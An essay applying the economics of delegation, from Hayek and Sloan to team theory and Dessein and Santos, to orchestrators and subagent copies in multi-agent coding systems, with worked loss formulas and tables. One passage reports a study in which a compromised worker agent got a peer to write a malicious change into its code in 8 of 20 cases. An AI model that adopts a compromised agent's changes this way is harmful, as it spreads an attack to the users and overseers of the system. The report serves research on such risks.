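# Adaptation versus coordination: how much discretion to give local units, from company divisions to AI subagents

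## What is being decided, and who knows what

Organizations face a trade-off between adaptation and coordination whenever they split work among units that each have information the others lack. A unit that adjusts to its own information does its part better, but the adjustment can make that part fit less well with the others, so whoever designs the organization has to decide how much discretion to give the units. Economists have studied this question since the 1940s, mostly for companies and their divisions. It now also arises in software, because AI systems that write code can split a job among several copies of one language model.

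*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work side by side, gives a small example. Two agents were changing the same program, which had a function called `edit_file` for editing a single file. To make the function handle several files at once, agent A renamed it `edit_files`, rewrote it to take a list, and told agent B. Agent B replied that it would keep working from the code it could see, where the function still had its old name. When their changes were combined, B's code received a list, treated it as one filename and crashed because no such file existed. Neither the old interface (the names, inputs and outputs through which one piece of code uses another) nor the new one suited both agents' tasks.

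Larger teams have the same problem. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, had a leader agent divide a software library into modules and hand them to three workers, which recorded the interfaces they agreed on. In 62% of the tasks, run with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 104 such libraries, a worker revised an interface that others relied on. When workers coordinated through free-form messages instead, rework caused by incompatible decisions at module boundaries used 22.2% of all tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), though a language model assigned the labels behind that figure.

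It is much less clear how often such clashes happen in ordinary work. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) took pairs of changes from the history of Django, a web framework, and found that the two changes interfered in one run out of 834. On tasks built around Django code to provoke a clash, the rate was 97%. The historical changes had already passed review, which may have removed most conflicts. Xia and colleagues also warn against reading the 97% as an estimate of real-world frequency.

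### Four arrangements

Suppose a leader has fixed the interfaces for three modules. A few files into the work, each worker finds that its interface doesn't suit its module. The leader could have set up the team in four ways, which differ in who decides the final interface and what that agent or person knows at the time.

1. Fixed plan: every worker builds to the agreed interface, whatever it has found.
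2. Central decision after reports: the workers tell the leader what they found, the leader chooses all the interfaces, and the workers build to those.
3. Local discretion without messages: each worker changes its own side as it sees fit, and has only the original plan to go by in guessing what the others will do.
4. Local discretion with messages: the workers tell each other what they found, and then each decides for its own module.

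The advantage of a fixed plan is that employees who follow it stay coordinated without communicating, however finely the organization has divided the work (Dessein and Santos 2006, *Adaptive Organizations*). Once employees may depart from the plan, restoring coordination afterwards takes communication. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, add that attention is scarce, so an organization can coordinate only a few of its tasks that way.

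Actual teams often combine these arrangements. In one of the set-ups that Xue and colleagues used for comparison, workers wrote their modules separately, and a manager then merged the finished modules one by one, testing as it went. This is local discretion without messages, followed by central repair. Their own protocol falls between a fixed plan and local discretion with messages. A worker may revise a recorded interface, but the software then prevents each worker that depends on the interface from finishing until that worker has read the new version.

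### The vocabulary

The worker in this example is a *local unit*, and the leader is the *centre*. The worker's *local conditions*, written θ, are the facts it finds in its files, on which its best choice depends. *Volatility*, σ², is the variance of those conditions around what the planner expected. An action that does not suit the unit's own conditions causes an *adaptation loss*, and actions that do not suit each other cause a *coordination loss*. The two-unit model in the next section adds these losses in one formula.

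A *decision right* is the right to choose an action. A unit has *local discretion* if it holds that right after it has seen its local conditions. The *response share*, r, measures the degree of discretion as the fraction of a change in local conditions that the unit passes into its action. For example, suppose the plan has modules exchange records in batches of 100, and one worker discovers that its data source would run best with 200. The worker's response share is 0 if it stays at 100, 0.5 if it moves to 150, and 1 if it moves to 200.

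### Where the question comes from

The classic argument for leaving the decision with the unit comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning of whole economies. Hayek observed that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half empty, which a shipper would know. A planning board cannot collect this knowledge in statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek also held that economic problems arise only through change, so nobody needs a new plan as long as things go on as expected. In the terms above, a fixed plan does little harm when volatility is low.

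Hayek added that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from his own surroundings alone. He also needs enough information about everyone else to fit his decision to theirs. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users of tin economize without needing to know why. Companies and software projects mostly lack such prices internally. No price changes when someone renames a function, for example, so the information has to reach others some other way.

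Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) looked at adaptation from inside the organization. Barnard, who had been president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, thought any organization's survival depended on constant internal readjustment to a fluctuating environment. He saw formal organization as "conscious, deliberate, purposeful" cooperation, which is very different from Hayek's traders responding to a price.

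Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, treated the two views as descriptions of different jobs. Hayek's traders adapt autonomously while Barnard's executives coordinate adaptation through administration, and an economy needs both. On whether a firm should buy a component or make it, Williamson argued that simple market contracts work well for generic goods, but hierarchy gains the advantage as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other and face large disturbances. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), he noted that independent parties can "read and react to signals differently" even when they all want a compatible response. So a team can fail to coordinate even if no one is selfish, which matters a good deal when the team consists of copies of one model.

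Within companies, the disagreement has been about how much headquarters must decide itself. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) contrasts two well-known views. One is that of the business historian Alfred Chandler, who wrote in 1977 that an enterprise of many units without a managerial hierarchy is "little more than a federation of autonomous offices". He thought such a federation might slightly reduce information and transaction costs, but could not provide the administrative coordination he considered the central function of modern business.

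Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, gave his division managers what he called absolute control over their operations and relied on committees for coordination. In 1923 he set up the General Technical Committee, where engineers from the divisions met to exchange ideas and resolve differences. It took no authority away from the division managers. Sometimes it approved a new device or recommended a policy. More often, Sloan recalled, it only passed information from one division to all the others.

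Chandler's hierarchy resembles a central decision after reports, and Sloan's committee resembles local discretion with messages. Neither account is much of a test, because Chandler was generalizing about a whole class of enterprise and Sloan was describing his own creation some forty years later. The two accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to, since General Motors had a headquarters, which created the committee.

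### Two reasons why messages fall short

The choice between the arrangements would matter far less if a local unit could effortlessly pass on everything it knew. Economists have given two separate explanations for why it cannot.

One is *limited communication*. Messages take time to write and read, and they leave things out. Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, studies organizations where this is the only problem. Everyone wants what is best for the organization, but information is scattered and hard to share. The crash over `edit_files` is an example. Agent A sent the message, but agent B still built on the old function. Communication can therefore fail even after a message is sent, and the size of the problem depends on how much the receiver still does not know, or does not use, when it acts.

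The other is *strategic communication*, in which senders distort what they know. A regional manager who expects headquarters to impose a compromise on product design has a reason to exaggerate how unusual the local customers are. Alonso and colleagues (2008) model this problem and assume no physical limit on messages.

The distinction matters because longer reports and better formats help with limited communication but not with a sender who gains by exaggerating.

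### From the firm to the orchestrator

A language-model agent is a model that a surrounding program, the *harness*, runs in a loop. On each pass, the model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model's only information about the job is in its *context*, the text of its instructions and of the results so far. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task into parts. A *subagent copy* is another instance of the same model that receives one of those parts and its own context.

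*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies three commercial coding systems that work this way. In OpenAI's Codex, the main agent delegates a piece of work, continues with its own, and exchanges messages with its subagents. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent writes a script that runs subagents in stages. In Moonshot's Kimi Code, the main agent launches a batch of subagents and waits for all of them to finish.

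One Kimi Code run shows how knowledge and decisions can be divided between a main agent and its subagents. The system had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent examined the original program, wrote the shared code, and after 17.5 minutes assigned 22 subcommands to 20 subagents. Each subagent received its own source files and a fixed common interface, and had discretion over its own commands within that interface. Only 92 of 440 tests passed, because the main agent waited for the whole batch until time ran out, not because of a clash at the interface. Some commands were still unwritten and the combined program was untested.

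In a multi-agent AI system, the orchestrator corresponds to the centre, each subagent to a local unit, and what a subagent finds in its part of the task to local conditions. A subagent's decision rights cover whatever its instructions and harness let it change. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports that most multi-agent systems confine subagents to reading and searching, because agents that write in parallel make implicit choices about style or edge cases that may conflict. In such a system, the centre decides after the subagents report. Cognition gives no figures to support "most", and subagents can write code in all three systems that Li and colleagues studied.

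Alonso and colleagues (2015) describe a division manager's information as having *depth*, because it covers one market in detail, and a headquarters manager's as having *breadth*, because it covers every market a little. Similarly, a subagent that has spent its run inside one module has depth, while an orchestrator that has read the whole specification and receives every report has breadth.

This mapping rests on assumptions, some safer than others. It assumes that the copies share weights (the numbers that training fixes in a model), but the designer could just as well give the subagents a different model. It also assumes that the copies have separate contexts, which is another design choice. The economics applies because of this separation, since sharing weights doesn't give one copy access to what another has just read.

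The assumption about motives is shakier. Subagent copies have no separate pay or careers, so they lack a manager's usual reason to favour his own division, and team theory looks like the natural starting point. But instructions can create a similar bias. A subagent told only to get its own module through its tests has a narrower goal than the project's. Outsiders can also interfere. Xue and colleagues compromised one worker in a team whose members all ran on the same model, and in 8 of 20 cases another worker wrote the malicious change into its code.

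In other respects the orchestrator may be better placed than a headquarters. In the model of Alonso and colleagues (2008), the firm can commit only to who decides, not to how headquarters will use the reports. A harness can mechanically enforce rules about how the orchestrator uses reports. Williamson gave a related explanation for why large firms do not acquire everything. An owner can promise to intervene in an acquired unit only when intervention pays, but the unit cannot trust that promise, because the owner keeps the accounts and can shift profits to itself. Copies of a model have no profits to divide, so this obstacle largely disappears. The orchestrator still has to know when intervening would help, and much of the evidence is in the subagents' contexts.

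## Comparing a fixed plan with local discretion in a two-unit case

Suppose the units all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. We can then calculate whether it is better to hold them to a plan or let them act on their own information, and with two units the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Team theory

Team theory makes this assumption. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) introduced the team as a "particularly simple form of organization", to be studied as a first step towards analysing organizations in general. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) dealt with the mathematics and was published in a statistics journal in 1962.

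A member's action may depend only on what that member can observe. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) calls this an information constraint. The designer therefore chooses *decision rules*, which specify what each member will do for each thing it might observe.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, suggested picturing a systems engineer who must program a set of computers, with communication channels of limited capacity, to get the most out of the whole system. The computers stood for managers, but the picture also applies almost directly to an orchestrator that writes instructions for its subagents.

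*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* gives another way to view a team, which suits copies of one model. If the members share their beliefs and preferences but can't share all their information, it treats the team as a single rational person with imperfect recall, who at each decision has forgotten some of what he knew at the others.

### The loss and the best response

Alonso and colleagues (2008) give each of two divisions a loss with two parts. One is the squared distance between the division's action and its local conditions, and the other is δ times the squared distance between the two actions. Adding up the two divisions' losses gives the loss of the team:

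L = (d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the actions, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the local conditions. All four are measured as deviations from the plan, so 0 means "as expected". We assume that the conditions are independent, each with mean 0 and variance σ². The results below are derived from this formula and these assumptions, not measured in any organization.

Take unit 1, which has seen θ₁ and has received no message. The parts of the loss that it can affect are its own adaptation loss and the coordination loss. Setting the derivative of their expected sum to zero gives

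(d₁ − θ₁) + 2δ(d₁ − E[d₂]) = 0

and therefore

d₁ = (θ₁ + 2δE[d₂]) / (1 + 2δ)

where E[d₂] is the action it expects from unit 2. Unit 2's rule is the mirror image. Averaging both rules over all possible conditions gives E[d₁] = 2δE[d₂]/(1 + 2δ), and the same with the units swapped. Only zero satisfies both equations, so each unit expects the other to be at the plan on average. What remains is

d₁ = θ₁ / (1 + 2δ), or r = 1/(1 + 2δ)

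This is the best response share without messages. If δ is 0, the units don't affect each other and each should adapt fully. If δ is 1, each should adjust by a third of any change. For example, the worker whose plan said batches of 100 records, but whose data source would run best with 200, should move to about 133 when δ is 1.

This solution still depends on the plan, because a unit with discretion and no messages needs some idea of what the other will do, and the plan supplies it. The unit does not need to know how strongly the other responds, because the other's actions average out to the plan whether its responses are large or small. If the two units had different plans in mind, the calculation would no longer hold.

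### Four losses compared

When both units use the same response share r, each fails to meet a fraction 1 − r of its local conditions, which costs (1 − r)²σ² per unit. The difference between their actions has variance 2r²σ², and the coordination loss is 2δ times that. So the expected loss is

2σ²[(1 − r)² + 2δr²]

The loss is 2σ² under a fixed plan (r = 0) and 4δσ² under full adaptation (r = 1). The best share, r = 1/(1 + 2δ), gives a loss of 2σ² · 2δ/(1 + 2δ).

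To see how much of this loss is due to silence, suppose instead that both units know both conditions. Minimizing L directly gives

d₁ = [(1 + 2δ)θ₁ + 2δθ₂] / (1 + 4δ)

with the mirror image for d₂. Alonso and colleagues derive the same weights for a headquarters that acts on its best estimates of the two conditions. Each action now misses its own target by 2δ/(1 + 4δ) of the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, and the two actions lie 1/(1 + 4δ) of that difference apart. Squaring and adding the pieces gives 2δ(θ₁ − θ₂)²/(1 + 4δ). The average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 2σ², so the expected loss is 2σ² · 2δ/(1 + 4δ).

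With σ² = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Need for coordination (δ) | Best share without messages (r) | Fixed plan | Best local rule | Full information | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 20 |

In the batch example, let δ = 1 and suppose the second worker's data source is exactly as the plan assumed. Under the plan, both workers keep their batches at 100, and the first worker's misfit produces a loss of 100², or 10,000. Under the best local rule, the first worker moves to 133 and the total loss falls to about 6,700, a third of which is coordination loss. With full information, the first moves to 160 and the second to 140, for a total loss of 4,000. The second worker can now use information about the first worker's conditions, so it accepts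 some misfit of its own to bring the two batches closer together. Under full adaptation, the batches are 200 and 100, so neither worker has any misfit, but the coordination loss is 20,000.

The best local rule has a smaller loss than the plan in every row of the table, but its advantage shrinks as δ grows. With δ = 5, it cuts the plan's loss by only 9%, while full information cuts it by more than half. So when coordination matters a great deal, discretion helps little without communication. Messages are hardly worth sending when coordination matters very little, because a unit that considers only itself already does nearly as well as a fully informed one.

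Volatility doesn't affect how far a unit should respond, since σ² doesn't appear in r, but the benefit of responding is proportional to σ². Because the units' conditions are independent, responding adds a benefit of σ²/(1 + 2δ) for each unit, whatever the other does. So if one division faces a volatile market and the other a quiet one, the organization can give discretion to the first and hold the second to the plan.

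### When the plan wins

A unit that moderates its response by the right amount does better than the plan however large δ is, as long as there is some volatility. Its best rule can't be worse than the plan, because staying at the plan is one of the rules a unit with discretion can choose.

Local discretion still beats the fixed plan when a unit gets only a noisy reading of its conditions, provided it knows how noisy the reading is. The unit can form its best estimate of the conditions and respond to that estimate by the usual share. If the estimate captures half the variance of the conditions, the gain over the plan is half as large.

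So the fixed plan does better than local discretion only if something goes wrong that the calculation so far leaves out, which can happen in three ways.

**If the units over-respond**, the fixed plan can do better than local discretion. The loss falls as r rises from 0 to its best value, then rises symmetrically, so at twice the best value it equals the plan's loss at r = 0. The plan therefore does better when r is above 2/(1 + 2δ). With δ = 1 that limit is two thirds, so a worker that moved its batch size from 100 to 170 would have done better to leave it at 100. With δ below one half, the limit is above 1, so even full adaptation (r = 1) beats the plan.

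Even an unselfish unit can over-respond if it underestimates how much others depend on it. If it uses the right formula but believes that the need for coordination is δ′, it will respond by 1/(1 + 2δ′). The plan then does better only if the true δ is more than 2δ′ + ½. When the true δ is 1, believing it is 0.2 leads to a loss of 2.2, compared with 2 under the plan, while believing it is 0.5 leads to a loss of 1.5. The units can therefore misjudge δ by a fair amount and still do better than the plan, but they may do worse if they don't know that anyone depends on them at all.

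**The units act erratically.** Suppose each unit with discretion applies the right share on average, but its actions also vary for reasons unrelated to its conditions, with variance v. If the two units' errors are independent, they add v to each adaptation loss and 2v to the average squared gap between the actions. This raises the total loss by 2v(1 + 2δ). Without the errors, discretion would reduce the total loss by 2σ²/(1 + 2δ), so the plan does better if v is greater than σ²/(1 + 2δ)².

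This threshold is also the variance of the useful adjustment, θ/(1 + 2δ), so the plan does better once the noise in a unit's actions varies more than its useful response to local conditions. With δ = 1 and σ² = 1, the threshold is one ninth, so a small amount of noise is enough to favor the plan. The comparison assumes that units carry out a fixed plan without such errors. Noise that would also occur under the plan does not count against discretion.

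Copies of one model may not make independent errors. If both units always made the same error, each would fit its own conditions less well, but the error would not move their decisions further apart. The threshold would then be σ²/(1 + 2δ), or one third in the example. Whether copies do err in the same direction is an empirical question.

**Discretion takes effort.** Each unit has to examine its conditions and choose an action, and somebody may have to check the choice afterwards. The fixed plan is better if this effort outweighs the benefit of discretion, which is 2σ²/(1 + 2δ) for the two units together. With σ² = 1, the benefit is 0.67 when δ = 1 and 0.18 when δ = 5. This is probably the most common reason for keeping to a plan in tightly coupled work. Good local judgement would still help there, but too little to justify the effort.

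### Correlated conditions

The two units' local conditions often have something in common. For example, two workers may both find that the shared database is slower than the plan assumed. A worker that discovers this also learns about the other's situation, and can expect it to adjust in the same direction.

Let ρ be the correlation between θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose that a unit's best guess of the other's conditions is ρ times its own, as it is when the two are jointly normal. If unit 2 responds by r, unit 1 now expects it to be at rρθ₁ rather than at the plan. Putting this into the best response from before gives

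r = (1 + 2δrρ) / (1 + 2δ)

and solving for r gives

r = 1 / (1 + 2δ(1 − ρ))

The expected loss changes in the same way, with δ(1 − ρ) replacing δ. Positive correlation therefore has the same effect as a lower need for coordination. With δ = 1 and σ² = 1, raising the correlation from zero to one half increases the best share from a third to a half and lowers the loss from 1.33 to 1. With perfect correlation, the units can adapt fully and still match, so the loss is zero.

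A correlation of −1 lowers the best share to a fifth and raises the loss to 1.6. Each unit can infer that the other's conditions are the opposite of its own, so they have nothing to tell each other. The loss therefore equals the full-information loss for that correlation and comes entirely from the conflict between their needs.

Correlation also makes one unit's best response depend on the other's discretion, since a unit can expect the other to move in the same direction only if the other is free to move. With δ = 1 and ρ = ½, a unit should adjust by half of the change in its local conditions if the other does the same, but by only a third if the other has to keep to the plan.

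This correlation is between facts in the two parts of the task, so giving both parts to copies of the same model does not create it. Whoever divides the work has some influence on the correlation, because the division determines which facts end up in both parts.

### When individual best responses are best for the team

The derivation produced a pair of rules that neither unit could improve by changing its own rule alone. Team theorists call such a pair *person-by-person optimal*. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, note that this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium, here between players with a common goal. *Team optimality* is a stronger requirement that no other pair does better, even if both units change their rules at once.

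Radner's theorem gives conditions under which the weaker property is enough. In the version that Yüksel and Saldi present, the actions are real numbers, the loss is convex and smooth in them, and the team is *static*, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes. Under some further technical conditions, a set of rules is team-optimal if no member can reduce the expected loss by a small change in its own action, given what it has observed. If the loss is strictly convex, no other set of rules is as good. Radner's original theorem also required local finiteness, a restrictive condition that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed, according to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018).

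The two-unit loss is strictly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl. If a smooth bowl is level both north–south and east–west at some point, that point is the bottom. Responding by 1/(1 + 2δ) is therefore the best pair of rules of any form, including rules that ignore small changes and react only to large ones.

Many decisions in software aren't like this. Suppose that two workers must each build to interface A or interface B, and that their code fails if they choose differently. Each worker's files favour A or B with equal probability, independently of the other's. Building to the interface that its files don't favour costs a worker 1, and a mismatch costs the team 5. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

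If both workers always build to A, each has the wrong interface for its files half the time, and the expected loss is 1. If each follows its own files, they mismatch half the time, and the expected loss is 2.5. Neither worker can reduce this loss by changing its own approach alone. If one switched to always choosing A, the two would still mismatch half the time, and that worker would also have the wrong interface for its own files half the time, raising the expected loss to 3. So the two workers can share a goal, respond to each other as well as possible, and still do much worse than they would under a fixed plan.

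The opposite error is also possible. If a mismatch adds a loss of only 1.6, following the files gives a loss of 0.8, while the plan still gives 1. But if only one worker departed from the plan, the loss would rise to 1.3, so a team that started with the plan and considered one change at a time would keep it.

The rule that always beat the plan relied on small responses, but the workers have to choose either interface A or interface B. The renamed `edit_file` function was a choice of this kind, since the other agent's code could call it only by the old name or the new one. For such choices, the designer who writes the instructions can't rely on each unit to find its own best response and has to compare whole sets of rules and pick one for everybody.

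That may be easy with two workers and two interfaces, but it gets harder as the numbers grow. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Radner found linear rules to be optimal when the loss is quadratic and all the uncertainty is Gaussian, whereas Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general team problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) gives sufficient conditions for yes-or-no problems to be easier to solve. It also considers letting several members change their decisions together, which would get the two workers in the example above out of either trap.

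The requirement that the team be static is also easy to break. If one worker reads what another has written before making its own choice, its information includes the other's action. Radner's conditions then no longer apply as they stand, even if every choice can vary continuously.

### Prices and quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) makes a well-known economic comparison with much the same structure. A centre wants to regulate the output of some good, such as clean air, without knowing exactly what it costs to produce. It can either order a fixed quantity or set a price and let the producer, who will learn the true cost, choose the most profitable output. An ideal instruction would say what to do for every possible cost, but Weitzman considered that too complicated to draw up and send.

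His result depends on two slopes. Let C″ be the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, B″ the rate at which marginal benefit changes (a negative number), and σ² the variance of marginal cost. The advantage of the price over the quantity is then approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the quantity is better if marginal benefit is steeper. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the choice, as long as it is independent of the uncertainty about costs, because it causes the same expected loss under both instruments. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same criterion applies to each of several jurisdictions that interact strategically, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

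In the terms of the two-unit case, Weitzman's producer over-responds. If marginal cost turns out higher than expected by an amount a, the producer cuts output by a/C″, because it considers only the price and its own costs. A fully informed centre would cut output by a/(C″ + |B″|), because it would also count the lost benefit. The best response is therefore 1/(1 + |B″|/C″) times the producer's, which is the formula for r with |B″|/C″ in place of 2δ. A fixed quantity does better than a price when the producer responds more than twice as strongly as it should, which happens exactly when |B″| is greater than C″. Likewise, in the two-unit model, the plan does better than full adaptation when 2δ is greater than 1.

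This explains why Weitzman's conclusion is more favourable to plans than the one reached above. He compared a fixed quantity with a producer who responds fully to his own costs, not with one who holds back for the sake of the whole. On that comparison, he saw "a rather fundamental reason" to favour quantities where work needs close coordination. His example was the production of specialized ball bearings inside a large organization. If too few arrive, the machines and materials waiting for them stand idle all along the line, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings. He also mentioned that Ford and General Motors had experimented with internal prices about a decade earlier, then returned to more traditional planning.

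Weitzman's model and the two-unit case seem to disagree about correlation. In Weitzman's model, with many producers of the same good, the case for prices is stronger when the producers' costs are independent. In the two-unit case, positive correlation favours discretion. The results differ because Weitzman's producers contribute to a total, so independent variations partly cancel while correlated ones add up. The two units have to match, so it helps if they move together. Replacing (d₁ − d₂)² with (d₁ + d₂)² in the two-unit loss changes the best share to 1/(1 + 2δ(1 + ρ)), and positive correlation then calls for less discretion. Two subagents that must agree on a file format have to match, but two that draw on one budget of computing time contribute to a total. If the second pair discover that both their tasks are harder than expected, each has a reason to hold back.

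## Dividing the work and paying for communication

The two-unit case took the division of work as given and assumed that the units either heard nothing from each other or knew everything. A designer can usually change both the division of work and the amount of communication. If two tasks keep clashing, one worker can do both, and if workers keep surprising each other, they can spend more time in meetings. Dessein and Santos built a model in which the designer weighs the drawbacks of these remedies against the benefit of letting workers adapt.

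In one of their examples, several groups at Kodak would design the parts of a camera at the same time, all starting from the same basic design. Each group would then make changes, many of them improvements, without telling the others. When the camera was supposed to go into production, the parts usually didn't fit together, and the groups had to start over.

### The response share with many tasks

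In the model, a job consists of n tasks, and each worker (a local unit) does t of them. Every task has a *primary action*, which should suit the task's local conditions, and n − 1 *complementary actions*, each of which should match the primary action of one other task. For example, the team that writes an operating system's process manager has to decide how the process manager will work (the primary action) and how its code will deal with the network module (a complementary action). The weight φ measures how much it matters that primary actions suit their local conditions, and the weight β measures how much it matters that complementary actions match the other tasks' primary actions.

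Before anyone acts, the workers send each other messages about what they have found. Each message gets through with probability p and is otherwise pure noise. The sender never learns whether it got through. All the workers want what is best for the organization.

Consider one task with local conditions θ and primary action a, both measured as deviations from the plan. If a worker elsewhere has understood the message about this task, his complementary action matches a exactly. If not, his best guess is that the task has stayed at the plan, so he misses by a. Tasks that the same worker holds always match. That leaves n − t tasks in other hands, each of which misses with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

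φ(a − θ)² + β(n − t)(1 − p)a²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = rθ, where

r = φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p))

This has the same form as the response share in the two-unit case, with β(n − t)(1 − p)/φ in place of 2δ. The product β(n − t)(1 − p) measures the harm a worker does to others by departing from the plan. It is the loss from one mismatch, times the number of tasks other workers do, times the chance that the person doing each of those tasks hasn't understood the message. If the product is zero, because one worker does all the tasks or every message is understood, the worker should adapt fully.

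Suppose there are 12 tasks, with φ = 3 and β = 1. A worker who has one task and can't send messages should adjust by 21% of any change in local conditions. This share rises to 33% if the worker has six tasks, and to 35% if the worker still has one task but half of all messages get through. With both six tasks and half of all messages getting through, it rises to 50%.

Real messages often convey only part of what the sender knows about local conditions. Let S be the *residual variance share*, the fraction of the variance in local conditions that remains unknown to the receiver after a message. For the all-or-nothing messages above, S averages 1 − p. The expected loss is the same if every message arrives but leaves a fraction S of the variance unknown, so S can replace 1 − p in the formula.

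As β(n − t)(1 − p) becomes very large compared with φ, r approaches zero and the rule approaches a fixed plan. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon called this coordination by plan and contrasted it with coordination by feedback, in which people pass on new information. Dessein and Santos call these *ex ante* and *ex post* coordination, before and after the fact. In their model, organizations mix the two, and r measures how much coordination they leave for afterwards.

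In this model, the conflict between adaptation and coordination comes entirely from dividing the work, since a worker who held all 12 tasks would have no loss of either kind. In the two-unit case, by contrast, some loss remained even with full information, because each unit had a single action that had to suit its own conditions and also match the other unit's action.

### How broad to make each job

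Giving one worker everything is rarely sensible, because people who do many different things are less productive at each, as in Adam Smith's pin factory. Dessein and Santos represent this by a labour cost per task, h(t), which rises with the number of tasks in a job. If the workers use the best response share, the expected loss per task is

φσ²(1 − r) + h(t)

The designer chooses t to minimize it. Bundling one more task into a worker's job saves roughly β(1 − p)r²σ² for each task that it has to match. This is because a task held by someone else misses the worker's primary action with probability 1 − p, and the average squared miss is r²σ².

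Once workers pass on less than half of any change, further interdependence favours narrower jobs. Economists had generally expected it to produce broader ones. Becker and Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how far a firm can specialize, so a rise in that cost should mean less specialization. But a higher β affects the saving from bundling in two ways. Each mismatch does more harm, which raises the saving, but workers also depart less from the plan, which lowers r² and reduces the saving. The first effect is stronger only when r, the share of a change that workers pass on, is above one half.

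Tasks come in whole numbers, so the exact condition is slightly different. When the designer compares jobs of t tasks with broader jobs of t′ tasks, more interdependence makes the broader jobs less attractive if φ is less than β(1 − p)√((n − t)(n − t′)). The threshold is still a response share of one half, but the share is now calculated using the geometric mean of the number of outside tasks in the two designs.

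Better messages reduce the same term, β(1 − p), so their effect is the reverse. If r is above one half, they reduce the need for broad jobs, as most people would expect. If r is below one half, they lead workers to adapt so much more that bundling becomes more valuable.

Dessein and Santos illustrate both results with 12 tasks and σ² = 2. In their first example, nobody can send messages, and the labour cost per task is 1/(13 − t) when each worker does t tasks. This cost rises from 0.08 for one task to 0.14 for six and 1 for all 12. With φ = 0.23, the formulas give the following designs.

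| Importance of coordination (β) | Best number of tasks per worker (t) | Response share (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |

The tasks at the top of the table hardly affect each other, so there is no reason to bundle them, while workers at the bottom follow the plan so closely that bundling would fix little. The assembly line is an extreme case of the latter. Its tasks depend on each other completely, each worker does only one, and the firm scripts every movement.

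If adaptation matters more (φ = 1.45), the best job size instead rises to six tasks and then jumps to all 12 when β passes about 0.1. For very large β, the firm has only two reasonable options. One worker can do everything, at a labour cost of h(n) per task, or specialists can follow the plan exactly, at a cost of φσ² + h(1) per task. The single worker is better if φ is greater than (h(n) − h(1))/σ², which is about 0.46 in this example.

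In the second example, β is 1, φ is 3, and the labour cost is t/(12 − t), which rules out giving one worker everything. This time the quality of messages varies.

| Chance that a message gets through (p) | Best number of tasks per worker (t) | Response share (r) | Loss per task | Loss per task with one task per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.27 | 4.56 | 4.57 |
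| 0.4 | 3 | 0.36 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.48 | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As more messages get through, starting from none, jobs become broader, and they narrow again only once most messages get through. Jobs are broadest where the response share is close to one half. The response share rises all the way down the table, so in this example better communication always gives workers more discretion, even though it first reduces specialization and then increases it.

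The last two columns show that bundling tasks achieves little in this example. At p = 0.6, giving each worker four tasks instead of one reduces the loss by less than 2%, while raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces it by more than a quarter. Bundling matters much more in the first example, where, with φ = 1.45 and β = 0.05, the loss is 27% lower with jobs of six tasks than with jobs of one. The examples show that specialization can rise or fall, but the size of the effect depends on labour costs that Dessein and Santos chose for illustration.

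Unlike in the two-unit case, volatility here indirectly affects how far workers should respond. It still doesn't appear in the formula for r, but it raises the value of bundling without raising the labour cost. More volatile conditions therefore lead to broader jobs, and workers with broader jobs should respond more.

A 1991 model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom implies the opposite. Its managers have limited time to collect information, so greater uncertainty makes it more useful for each of them to specialize in a small area. The predictions differ because the models have different bottlenecks. Volatility is a reason for narrow jobs if workers struggle to find out what is going on in their own part, but for broad jobs if they know their own part well and can't easily tell the others.

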